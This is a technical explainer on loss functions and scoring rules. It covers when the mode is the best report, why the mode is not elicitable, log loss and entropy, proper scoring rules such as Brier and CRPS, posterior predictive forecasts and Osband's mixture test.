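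Suppose the owner only has to say whether the repair will be long (ten days) or short, and a wrong "short" incurs three times the loss of a wrong "long". Then c, the loss from a wrong "long", is 0.5, and the threshold is 0.25. A long repair has a probability of 0.30, which is above the threshold, so the owner should say "long" even though a short repair is more than twice as likely. The expected loss is 0.35 for saying "long" and 0.45 for saying "short".

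The threshold can also vary from case to case. In an example from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a bank has to approve or refuse a card payment of x dollars. If the bank approves, it earns 2% of a legitimate payment and loses the whole of a fraudulent one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20, because it annoys the customer. To maximize its expected return, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud is above (20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x). That is about 40% for a payment of $10, 15% for $100 and less than 4% for $1,000. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that has a 95% chance of being legitimate.

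With three or more classes, the mode may not minimize expected loss even if mistaking one class for another always has the same loss as the reverse mistake. Suppose a patient has a cold with probability 0.4 or one of two strains of flu with probability 0.3 each. Confusing a cold with either strain has a loss of 1, but confusing the two strains has a loss of only 0.5. Predicting a cold has an expected loss of 0.6, while predicting either strain has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. Either strain is therefore a better prediction than a cold, even though a cold is the most probable illness.

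Equal costs are rare in real applications, according to two textbooks that Gneiting cites, and he suggests that practitioners work with class probabilities instead of single labels. Elkan also recommends estimating the probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards. The alternative is to change the mix of training examples until a threshold of one half gives the right decisions. For example, keeping only a third of the short repairs in the training data imitates a threshold of 0.25 for long repairs, because it turns odds of 1 to 3 into even odds. Elkan proves the general formula for this, but argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. Rebalancing also has to be repeated whenever the costs change.

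### The most probable hypothesis

When a forecaster has several hypotheses about how the outcome arises, the most probable outcome can differ from the one the most probable hypothesis predicts. Mitchell gives a simple example in *Bayesian Learning*. Three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. For a new case, the first predicts plus and the other two predict minus. Minus has a total probability of 0.6, so it is the best guess, even though the most probable hypothesis predicts plus.

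A forecaster who follows the most probable hypothesis here is wrong 60% of the time, while one who adds up the probabilities is wrong 40% of the time. Mitchell describes another method, the Gibbs algorithm, which draws a hypothesis at random according to the probabilities and uses its prediction. In this case it is wrong 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48), which is still better than following the most probable hypothesis. Under certain conditions, its expected error rate is at most twice the best possible.

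The best guesses may not match the predictions of any single hypothesis. Suppose there are three new cases and each hypothesis predicts plus for a different one and minus for the other two. Minus then has a probability of at least 0.6 in every case, so the best guess is minus all three times, which none of the hypotheses predicts. Zero-one loss gives the mode of whatever the forecaster has to name, which is the most probable hypothesis when the task is to name the true hypothesis, and the mode of the predictive distribution when the task is to predict the next outcome.

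### Continuous quantities and tolerance windows

Suppose that a repair can take any length of time and that the owner measures it exactly. The probability that it equals any particular number is zero, so every report has an expected zero-one loss of 1. The usual remedy is to accept any report within some distance δ of the outcome:

L(r, y) = 0 if |r − y| ≤ δ, and 1 otherwise.

The expected loss is then 1 − P(r − δ ≤ Y ≤ r + δ). The best report is the midpoint of the most probable interval of width 2δ, which statisticians call the *modal midpoint*.

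This midpoint can change a great deal with the tolerance. For the four original repair times, 0 days is a best report if δ is less than half a day. If δ is 1 day, the best report is 1 day, because the window from 0 to 2 days has a probability of 0.70. If δ is 5 days, the best report is 5 days, because every possible outcome is within 5 days of it, even though no repair takes 5 days. *Classification of small-ball modes and maximum a posteriori estimators* (Klebanov, Lambley and Sullivan, 2023) gives a similar example with a continuous density that has two narrow peaks close together. The best window is centred between them.

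Textbooks often say that the best report approaches the mode as the window shrinks. If the density f is continuous and δ is small, the window from r − δ to r + δ has probability of about 2δf(r), which is largest where the density is highest. For example, a waiting time with density e^(−y) has its mode at 0. The best window runs from 0 to 2δ, so the best report is δ, which approaches 0 as the window shrinks.

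Bayesian statisticians use this argument to justify a common estimate of a parameter, the mode of its *posterior*, which is the parameter's distribution after seeing the data. They call this mode the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate. If the argument were always valid, the MAP estimate would be a limit of best reports, much as the posterior mean and median are themselves best reports.

Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, showed that the argument has a gap. As the window shrinks, the average density inside it approaches the density at the report for almost any fixed report, but it may do so much more slowly in some places than in others. The best window therefore need not end up near the peak.

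In their counterexample, the density has a sharp spike of height 1 at 0 and a plateau near each of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The nth plateau has a height of 1 − 1/2ⁿ and a width of about 1/2ⁿ, so the plateaus become higher and narrower but stay lower than the spike, and the mode is 0. The density falls so steeply on both sides of the spike that even a narrow window there includes much lower values. In a window with a total width of 1/16, the average density is 0.83 around the spike and about 0.93 on the fourth plateau, which is just wide enough to fill the window. For narrower windows, later plateaus have a higher average density than the spike, so the best report moves further from the mode as the tolerance shrinks.

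Bassett and Deride also give a condition under which the claim holds. For some height, the region where the density is at least that high must be bounded and contain more than isolated points. The counterexample doesn't meet this condition because, for any height below 1, infinitely many plateaus are higher, and they continue out to infinity. Any density with a single peak, including the normal density, meets it.

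Even without the condition, the mode is close to optimal when the window is small. In the counterexample, the average density around the spike also approaches 1 as the window narrows, so the mode's disadvantage disappears. Two reports can therefore be far apart and have almost the same expected loss.

When the unknown is a whole function instead of a few numbers, it often has no ordinary density to maximise. Mathematicians instead define a mode by comparing the probabilities of small balls around different points as the balls shrink. Klebanov and colleagues found exactly ten distinct definitions of this kind that satisfy their basic requirements. All ten agree for an ordinary continuous density.

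### Why no loss gives the mode of every density

Each tolerance δ gives a different loss, and none of these losses always gives the mode. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution *elicitable* if there is a loss whose expected value is minimized only by reporting that feature. Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that the mode of a continuous quantity is not elicitable if the distribution can have any density.

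The proof uses peaks that are very high but contain almost no probability. For example, a standard normal density has its peak at 0, with a height of 0.40. Moving 0.1% of the probability into an interval of width 0.001 around 5 raises the density there to about 1, so the mode moves from 0 to 5. The expected value of any bounded loss hardly changes, and there is a 37% chance that none of a thousand observations would fall in the new peak.

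Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021) point out in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* that most real applications do not involve such spikes. They also prove that the mode is not elicitable even if every density under consideration is continuous and has a single peak.

Their proof starts by supposing that some loss does give the mode. Consider single-peaked densities with the peak at 2 that become flatter and flatter, approaching the uniform density on the interval from 0 to 10. For each of them, a report of 2 has a smaller expected loss than a report of 8. In the limit, 2 must be at least as good as 8 under the uniform density. Densities with their peak at 8 can approach the same uniform density, so 8 must also be at least as good as 2. The two reports therefore have the same expected loss under the uniform density on this interval, and likewise on every other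 interval that contains both 2 and 8.

The reports 2 and 8 tie on the interval from 2 to 8 and on the interval from 2 to 9, so they also tie on the piece from 8 to 9, and likewise on every other piece above 8. They therefore have the same loss at almost every outcome above 8 and, by the same reasoning, at almost every outcome below 2. Since 2 and 8 could have been any two numbers, the loss can depend only on whether a report is too high or too low, not on the size of the error. When the outcome falls between the two reports, one is too low and the other too high, and flattening densities a second time shows that the direction of the error makes no difference either. All reports then have the same expected loss, so the loss cannot give the mode.

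The result requires a wide range of possible densities. A forecaster who knew that the distribution was normal could find the mode with squared loss, because the mode of a normal distribution is also its mean.

Unlike the variance, which can be computed from the averages of Y and Y², the mode cannot be computed from any finite number of other elicitable features. Dearborn and Frongillo (2020) proved this in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* for features that are *identifiable*, meaning that some function of the report and the outcome averages to zero exactly when the report is correct. For the mean, this function is the error.

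The proof uses a density with many separate bumps of almost equal height. Keeping k features fixed imposes k linear equations on the heights. With enough bumps, the heights can change while all k features stay the same, and because the heights were almost equal, the change can make a different bump the highest. The two densities then have the same k features but different modes, so no formula based on those features can give the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo extend the proof to mixtures of normal densities and to the modal midpoint for a fixed tolerance, even though tolerance loss elicits that midpoint directly.

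### Estimating the mode in practice

Heinrich also simulated the common practice of estimating the mode with a narrow window, in an experiment that Dearborn and Frongillo describe and repeat. The true density is a mixture of two normal densities, one with weight 0.25, mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the other with weight 0.75, mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5. The mode is at the narrow peak near −2. Heinrich tried six tolerances from 0.5 down to 0.001, with 1,000 trials for each, and used the report with the lowest average loss in the sample as the estimate. At every tolerance, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the other peak in at most 438 of the 1,000 trials. Dearborn and Frongillo drew 10,000 observations in each trial and found that the estimate was closer to the true mode in between 0 and 447 trials.

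This was a very hard test, because the two peaks are almost equally high, at about 0.205 and 0.199. At the widest tolerance, 0.5, the most probable window is at the broad peak, with a probability of 0.196, compared with 0.177 at the narrow one. The estimates at this tolerance matched the right window but not the mode. Dearborn and Frongillo's table puts the true modal midpoint near −2 even at this tolerance, so by that measure these estimates missed the window too.

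At a tolerance of 0.1, the best window at the narrow peak is only slightly more probable than the best one at the broad peak. On average, they contain about 408 and 399 of 10,000 observations, respectively, and each count typically varies by about 20 from sample to sample. The broad peak also has many windows that are almost as good as its best one, so there are more chances for one of them to have an unusually high count. This helps explain why the estimates were wrong more than half the time. The simulation shows that even a large sample may not reveal which of two similar peaks is higher, but it provides little evidence about densities with one clear peak.

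A forecaster can still approach the mode by narrowing the window as data accumulate. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) therefore calls the mode "asymptotically elicitable" and uses smoothed windows to test whether forecasts are modes. This method converges slowly. Halving its sampling error takes more than eleven times as much data, compared with four times as much for a mean.

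They applied their test to nearly 4,000 answers from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they expect to earn in four months. The answers were inconsistent with means and with medians, but not with modes, so people may be reporting the income they consider most likely. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test for modes needs more data to detect an error. Federal Reserve staff forecasts of US economic output, by contrast, were consistent with means but not with medians or modes.

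### How the mode depends on the scale

Even when a density has one clear peak, the location of the peak depends on the scale. Switching from days to hours makes no difference, because it stretches every part of the scale equally. Switching from days to the logarithm of days does, because it stretches short times and compresses long ones. If g is a smooth, strictly increasing or decreasing function, the density of g(Y) at the point g(y) is

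f(y)/|g′(y)|.

The factor 1/|g′(y)| varies along the scale and can move the peak, a problem that *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) describes for MAP estimates.

Suppose the logarithm of a time is normal with mean m and variance v, so that the time itself is lognormal. On the logarithmic scale the peak is at m, which corresponds to a time of exp(m). To find the peak on the original scale, write t for log y. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density of the time is

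−t − (t − m)²/(2v).

The extra −t comes from the change of scale. The slope of this expression is zero at t = m − v, so the mode of the time is exp(m − v). The median time is exp(m) whichever scale we use to find it.

The difference can be large. Suppose the time a hiker needs for one kilometre, in hours, is lognormal with m = 0 and v = 1. The hiker's speed, in kilometres per hour, is one divided by this time.

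| What the forecaster reports | Time implied by the mode | Time implied by the median |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.37 hours | 1 hour |
| Logarithm of time | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Speed | 2.72 hours | 1 hour |

The most probable speed implies a time more than seven times as long as the most probable time. The forecaster's beliefs are the same in all three rows, but the tolerance differs. A forecaster should report a time close to 0.37 hours if errors of up to one minute are acceptable, and 1 hour if errors of up to 1% are acceptable. The choice of scale therefore depends on which errors are acceptable.

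Discrete outcomes do not have this problem, because relabelling the values leaves their probabilities unchanged. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* therefore suggests dividing a continuous scale into meaningful steps. The choice of steps still matters, since steps of equal length and steps of equal percentage can give different modes. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) instead proposes fixing a geometry, meaning a rule for measuring the size of a region, so that the peak is in the same place in every set of coordinates.

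Brand (2024), in *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation*, derives such a rule for parameters from a few assumptions about the loss, including that it must not depend on how one writes down the problem. The resulting estimate is the mode for a discrete parameter and the Wallace–Freeman estimate for a continuous one. The Wallace–Freeman estimate maximises the posterior density divided by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the parameter. Suppose a coin lands tails three times in a row and every chance of heads was equally plausible beforehand. The ordinary MAP estimate of the chance of heads is 0, while the Wallace–Freeman estimate is 0.125.

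The same issue arises in machine learning, where standard training with regularisation, a penalty that favours simple models, amounts to finding a MAP estimate of the model's parameters. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most probable parameters generally do not give the most probable function, and that rewriting a model can make any parameter setting the most probable one. Searching directly for the most probable function avoids this dependence on how the model is written, but for neural networks it can lead to useless solutions with infinite density. The researchers therefore tested an approximation that works for large networks. It tended to give more reliable probabilities than ordinary MAP estimation, which was often just as accurate.

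## Why does log loss give the full distribution?

So far the forecaster has reported a single value. In this section the forecaster reports a distribution q, which assigns a probability q(y) to every possible outcome y. The owner of the broken machine now states four probabilities instead of one number of days. Anyone who receives them can calculate the mean, median, mode or any quantile, so the owner doesn't need to know which loss the recipient faces.

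The expected-loss rule stays the same, but the loss now has to compare a distribution with an outcome. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened:

L(q, y) = −ln q(y).

The loss is zero when the report gave the outcome a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. If the owner reports probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, the loss is 0.92 when the repair takes no time, 1.90 when it takes 1 or 2 days, and 1.20 when it takes 10 days. These losses are in *nats*. Logarithms to base 2 give *bits* instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

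### Entropy and divergence

Let p be the distribution that the forecaster believes and q the one that the forecaster reports. Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits the expected log loss into two parts:

E[−ln q(Y)] = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)].

The first part, H(p), is the *entropy* of p. It measures the forecaster's uncertainty and does not depend on the report. The second part, D(p‖q), is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra expected loss from reporting q instead of p. Under squared loss, the variance corresponds to the entropy and (r − μ)² corresponds to the divergence.

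The divergence is never negative. To prove this, note that the curve ln t never rises above its tangent at t = 1, so ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(y)/p(y) and average over the outcomes for which p(y) is above zero:

−D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y)[q(y)/p(y) − 1] = Σ q(y) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the reported probabilities of these outcomes add up to at most 1. Both inequalities are equalities only if q equals p, so the believed distribution is the unique best report.

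In the repair example, the owner's true distribution has an expected log loss of 1.297 nats, which is its entropy. A uniform report of 0.25 for each value has a loss of ln 4, or 1.386 nats, whichever value occurs. The difference, 0.089 nats, is the divergence.

We can reach the same answer by shifting probability between outcomes. If we move 0.01 from 1 day to 0 days in the uniform report, the gain for 0 days lowers the expected loss at a rate of p/q = 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and the reduction for 1 day raises it at a rate of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The move therefore lowers the expected loss by about 0.01 nats. Moves like this stop helping only when p/q is the same for every outcome. Both distributions add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1 and q must equal p.

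A difference in log loss is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Du (2020) explains in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that an average advantage of one bit means a forecaster gave the actual outcomes about twice as much probability as a rival did. The owner's advantage of 0.089 nats over the uniform report corresponds to about 9% more probability per repair, which compounds to a factor of about 7,700 over 100 repairs. Adding log losses is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so minimising a model's average log loss is *maximum likelihood*, the classical method of picking the parameters that make the recorded data most probable.

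The order of the two distributions in D(p‖q) matters. If the owner's four probabilities are right but the report gives 0 days a probability of 1, the divergence is infinite. If 0 days really is certain and the report gives the four probabilities, the divergence is only 0.92 nats.

### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call a loss S(q, y) on reported distributions a *scoring rule*. It is *proper* if, for every pair of distributions p and q,

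E[S(p, Y)] ≤ E[S(q, Y)] when Y has distribution p.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who believe the distribution p can't improve their expected score by reporting a different distribution q. The rule is *strictly proper* if reporting a different distribution always makes their expected score worse. John McCarthy was the first to state this idea clearly, in 1956, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). Researchers have since used such rules to grade weather forecasts, elicit expert opinion and reward language models for stating their confidence honestly.

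Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the owner's reward is the probability that the report gave to the outcome, without the logarithm. An honest report earns the owner 0.40² + 0.15² + 0.15² + 0.30² = 0.295 on average. The owner would average 0.40 by claiming to be certain of 0 days, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. *Proper Local Scoring Rules* (Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen, 2012) shows how to turn almost any decision problem into a proper rule. The forecaster's score is the loss from the act that would be best if the reported distribution were true. With squared loss, only the mean of the reported distribution affects the score. The owner's honest report therefore gets the same score as a report of 0 days with probability 0.655 and 10 days with probability 0.345, because both have a mean of 3.45 days.

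Log loss is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, adds up squared errors over all the possible outcomes k:

S(q, y) = Σ (q(k) − 1{y = k})², where 1{y = k} is 1 if k is what happened and 0 otherwise.

For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is twice the squared error of the reported probability. Its expected value is again the sum of an unavoidable part, 1 − Σ p(k)², and a penalty, Σ (q(k) − p(k))², which is zero only when the reported distribution q equals p.

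For numerical outcomes, meteorologists most often use the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(x) be the reported probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

At each threshold x, the integrand is the squared error of the reported probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the integral adds these errors over all thresholds. CRPS also equals E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the reported distribution. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that CRPS is in the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when a report puts all its probability on one value, so it can be used to compare single-number forecasts with full distributions.

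| Report | Expected log loss (nats) | Expected Brier score | Expected CRPS (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.30 (honest) | 1.297 | 0.705 | 2.17 |
| 0.25 for each value | 1.386 | 0.750 | 2.21 |
| Certain of 0 days | infinite | 1.200 | 3.45 |
| Certain of 1 day | infinite | 1.700 | 3.25 |

The honest report has the lowest expected score in every column, but the ranking of the two certain reports varies by column. Strictly proper rules all have the same best report and can rank other reports differently.

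One construction produces all of these rules. For a yes-or-no event, it uses a concave curve H over the probabilities from 0 to 1 and the tangent to H at the reported probability q. The loss is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p weights these two heights by p and 1 − p, so the expected loss is the tangent's height at p. A tangent to a concave curve never falls below the curve, so the lowest possible expected loss is H(p), and reporting q = p achieves it. The curve q(1 − q) gives the squared error of the probability, and −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) gives log loss. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper scoring rule comes from a concave function in this way, much as every loss for the mean came from a convex one.

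### What only log loss can do

Log loss depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score and CRPS also depend on how the forecast spread the remaining probability. Suppose two forecasters predict how long a repair will take. Both give 0 days a probability of 0.40, and the repair takes 0 days. One spreads the other 0.60 equally over 1, 2 and 10 days, and the other puts it all on 10 days. Both have a log loss of 0.92, but their Brier scores are 0.48 and 0.72.

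A rule that depends only on the outcome and the probability it received is called *local*. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that log loss is essentially the only smooth rule that is both proper and local. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*, give the exact form for a finite list of more than two outcomes:

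S(q, y) = a(y) − λ ln q(y), with λ > 0.

The term a(y) depends only on the outcome and λ only sets the unit, so neither affects the best report.

Let the loss for outcome k be a smooth function s_k of the probability that the report gave to k. The honest report, which gives each outcome its true probability p_k, minimizes the expected loss. Moving a little probability from one outcome to another, as before, must therefore leave the expected loss unchanged to first order. This requires the product p_k s_k′(p_k) to be the same for every outcome. Now take three outcomes, hold p₁ fixed, and let p₂ vary while p₃ makes up the difference. The product for outcome 1 stays fixed, so the product for outcome 2 must too. Since p₁ can be as small as we like, p₂ s₂′(p₂) is constant over the whole range from 0 to 1. Calling this constant −λ gives s₂′(t) = −λ/t, and integrating gives s₂(t) = a₂ − λ ln t.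 The losses for the other outcomes have the same form, with the same λ.

With only two outcomes, the argument fails because fixing p₁ also fixes p₂. Every scoring rule is therefore local in this case, including the Brier score.

Bernardo wanted to help scientists who have to choose an experiment but cannot say what its results would be worth. Under log loss, the expected value of an experiment is the expected fall in entropy. When the workshop checks its shelves to find out whether the repair will take ten days, the expected entropy falls from 1.297 to 0.686 nats, so the check provides 0.611 nats of information. To the owner deciding whether to hire a replacement, the same check was worth up to 1.65 units. The figure in nats does not depend on a particular decision, so a scientist can calculate it without knowing how anyone will use the result.

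A weaker form of locality allows more rules. Parry and colleagues let the score depend on the density q at the outcome and on a fixed number of its derivatives there. The simplest new rule is the *Hyvärinen score*,

S(q, y) = (ln q)″(y) + ½[(ln q)′(y)]².

Multiplying the predicted density q by a constant leaves the Hyvärinen score unchanged, so the score works for models whose density is known only up to a constant factor. Log loss requires that factor, which can be very hard to compute. Waghmare and Ziegel note that fitting models with the Hyvärinen score has contributed to recent advances in generative modelling.

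### Is locality a merit?

Bernardo argued that when we judge a scientist's final conclusions, only the probability near the true value should count. This requirement, called locality, has some appeal because the other probabilities concern things that did not happen. But *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, an essay on the theorem with the same title as Bernardo's paper, says that locality is harder to justify than properness. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's argument debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that consider how far the predicted probability lies from the true value.

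Suppose a repair takes 2 days. One forecaster gave 1 day a probability of 0.8 and 2 days a probability of 0.2. Another gave 2 days a probability of 0.3 and 10 days a probability of 0.7. The second forecaster has the lower log loss, 1.20 compared with 1.61. The first has a much lower CRPS, 0.64 compared with 3.92, because most of the first forecaster's probability was only a day away from the truth. A customer planning the week would probably prefer the first forecast.

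Du replies that rules like CRPS can favour a forecast that ruled out what happened. Du's examples use two-peaked densities, but a discrete version is easy to check. One forecaster gives repair times of 0, 1, 9 and 10 days a probability of 0.25 each, another does the same for 5, 6, 14 and 15 days, and the repair takes 5 days. The first forecaster gave this outcome zero probability and the second gave it 0.25, yet the first has the better CRPS, 2.125 against 2.625. This happens because, for a given forecast, CRPS is lowest when the outcome is at the forecast's median, even if the forecast puts no probability there. Du shows that the Brier score for densities can rank forecasts in a similar way. Log loss always favours the forecast that gave the outcome more probability, because giving it r times as much lowers the loss by ln r.

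Switching from a quantity to a smooth, one-to-one function of it also leaves the difference between forecasters' log losses unchanged, because it changes each loss by the same amount, which depends only on the outcome. The mode, by contrast, moved when the hiker switched from time to speed. Rankings by CRPS can also change. In Du's example, two systems forecast wind speed, and the power in the wind is proportional to the cube of its speed. For speeds between about 11.5 and 11.9, one system has the better CRPS when they forecast speed, and the other does when they forecast speed cubed.

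Both rules are strictly proper, so neither encourages dishonesty. They differ in how they rank forecasts that are wrong in different ways, and the better rule depends on whether a near miss is useful. For blood groups, no wrong answer is nearer than another, so ignoring distance loses nothing. For repair times, most customers care how close the forecast was, which a local rule doesn't measure.

### The infinite penalty

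Log loss is unbounded, unlike the Brier score, as Dawid and colleagues note. If a forecaster gives zero probability to an outcome that then happens, the log loss is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Suppose repairs have a 0.001 chance of taking 30 days and a forecaster rounds this to zero. The expected log loss is infinite, even if the other probabilities are almost exactly right, while the expected Brier score rises by only about one millionth.

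Log loss gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. This penalty makes sense for a gambler who divides all of their money among the outcomes in proportion to their stated probabilities, because they lose everything the first time an outcome they gave zero probability occurs. Similarly, a Bayesian forecaster who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never raise it, no matter how much evidence they see. The penalty makes less sense when a single recording error can decide a comparison of thousands of forecasts.

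Log loss and the Brier score differ in how much weight they give to decisions at each probability threshold. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the reported probability of an event exceeds a threshold c, with a loss of c for an unnecessary precaution and 1 − c for a missed event. Gneiting and Raftery describe how, under mild conditions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events adds up the losses from such decisions, with a weight on each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss gives threshold c a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which is about 101 at c = 0.01 and only 4 at c = 0.5. This makes log loss better for rare disasters, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million affects what people should do. If nobody would act differently on such small probabilities, the Brier score better reflects what matters.

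For continuous quantities, log loss uses a density, which has no upper limit. Forecasters can exploit this when the recorded values are discrete. If a laboratory records temperatures in whole degrees, a forecaster can put extremely narrow spikes at the whole numbers and make the log loss as low as they like. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. Organisers can prevent it by asking for probabilities of the recorded values or by scoring with CRPS.

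### When the parameters are unknown

Forecasters often have several candidate models and are unsure which one is right. Suppose that, after seeing the data, the forecaster gives candidate θ a posterior probability of w(θ), and that the outcome would have distribution p_θ if θ were true. Averaging the candidates gives the *posterior predictive distribution*:

m(y) = Σ w(θ) p_θ(y), with an integral for a continuous parameter.

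The statistician John Aitchison showed in 1975 that m is the best report under log loss. Clarke and Yao (2023) restate the result in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average divergence between the candidates and a report q is

Σ w(θ) D(p_θ‖q) = Σ w(θ) D(p_θ‖m) + D(m‖q).

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only when q = m. The first term is also the forecaster's expected gain from learning the true parameter. The owner with no records thought the chance of a ten-day repair was equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.50. Learning which is right would lower the owner's expected log loss by about 0.10 nats.

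A coin shows how much can go wrong when a forecaster picks one candidate instead of averaging. Suppose every chance of heads θ between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at first, and the coin then lands heads three times in three tosses. The posterior density is 4θ³, which is highest at θ = 1. A forecaster who uses this mode reports that heads is certain and has an infinite loss if the next toss is tails. The posterior predictive probability of heads is the average of θ:

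∫ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5, with θ running from 0 to 1.

Reporting 4/5 has an expected log loss of 0.500 nats. Reporting the Wallace–Freeman estimate of θ, 0.875, would raise this to 0.523 nats.

Using the posterior mean of θ as if it were the true value gives the same answer as averaging over the posterior for a single toss, but not for several. If θ were known to be 0.8, the chance of ten more heads in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107. The posterior predictive probability is ∫ θ¹⁰ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/14, or 0.286, which is higher because θ may be close to 1. Ten tails in a row is also far more likely, at about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. The variance of the number of heads in ten tosses is 4 under the posterior predictive distribution, but only 1.6 if θ is fixed at 0.8. Kuboki warns that treating an estimate as the true parameter can seriously understate the spread of outcomes.

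The advantage of averaging does not always depend on having the right prior. Suppose a forecaster has n normal measurements with a known variance σ², an unknown mean and a sample average x̄. Treating x̄ as the true mean gives a normal forecast with variance σ². Averaging over a flat prior for the mean keeps the forecast normal and centred on x̄, but increases its variance to σ²(1 + 1/n). The expected divergence from the true distribution is 1/(2n) for the first forecast and ½ ln(1 + 1/n) for the second, which is smaller whatever the true mean is. These divergences are 0.50 and 0.35 nats with one measurement, and 0.050 and 0.048 with ten, so the correction matters mostly when data are scarce. *Bayesian Predictive Density Estimation* (George and Xu, 2010) reviews similar comparisons for outcomes with many dimensions.

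In the coin example, the prior matters a great deal. Someone who has examined the coin and is nearly sure it is fair should still report a probability close to one half after three heads. For complicated models, the average is often too hard to compute exactly, so some researchers train neural networks to approximate it.

### Scoring degrees of belief

Philosophers have used scoring rules to argue for *probabilism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) defines as the view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. James Joyce gave the best-known argument in 1998. Suppose the owner believes to degree 0.6 that the repair will be long and to degree 0.6 that it will be short. The squared errors of these beliefs add up to 0.52 whatever happens, while believing each to degree 0.5 gives 0.50, so the incoherent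 beliefs are certain to be less accurate. Joyce proved that, under certain conditions on the measure of inaccuracy, for any beliefs that violate the laws of probability there are coherent beliefs that are certain to be more accurate. The argument depends on the measure, as Richard Pettigrew explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. If exactly one of three statements is true, believing each to degree 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while believing each to degree 0 has an error of only 1, so the incoherent beliefs are more accurate by this measure. Log loss also fails if it scores only the true statements, because someone who fully believed every statement would have no loss. The proof that honest reports minimise expected log loss assumed that the reported probabilities add up to 1, which is part of what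 probabilism has to establish. Defenders therefore often require the measure to be strictly proper, but this needs its own justification. One argument, adapted from Joyce, is that for any probabilities there could be evidence that makes them the only rational beliefs, so under a good measure, someone who holds them should expect no other beliefs to be as accurate. Alan Hájek objects to a premise of Joyce's argument, that any set of probabilities could be the objective chances. People also have beliefs about the chances themselves, and it is not obvious that statements about chances have chances of their own. Pettigrew suggests that the objection might extend to statements about ethics or mathematics. Ben Levinstein offers a practical defence. If we score a belief by how well it guides decisions, averaged over a suitable range of possible decisions, the resulting score is strictly proper.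 This defence works only if the value of accurate beliefs comes from the decisions they support, which Joyce's purely epistemic argument was meant to avoid assuming.

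## Can a loss ask for a variance, an interval or a tail average?

Forecasters often report more than a single number but less than a full distribution. They might add a variance to the mean, give a range, or state the average of the worst cases. Some of these features have their own loss that rewards honest reports. Others have one only when reported with a second number, and the shortest interval with a given coverage has no such loss in general.

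### Osband's mixture test

A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some loss makes it the only best report. In 1985 Kent Osband found a simple test for this, which Gneiting states and proves in a general form. If two distributions share a value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must have that value too. In a mixture, a possibly biased coin toss decides which of the two distributions the outcome comes from.

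To prove this, suppose that t is the best report under both F and G, and that the outcome comes from G with probability p. The expected loss of a report r is then

(1 − p) E_F[L(r, Y)] + p E_G[L(r, Y)].

Any report other than t makes both terms larger, so t is also the best report for the mixture.

The mean passes this test. If repairs at two workshops both take 3.45 days on average, so do repairs at a workshop picked by a coin toss. The variance fails because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, but an even mixture of the two has variance 0.25. No loss on a single reported number can elicit the variance, because 0 would have to be the best report for both certain outcomes, and it would then also be the best report for the mixture.

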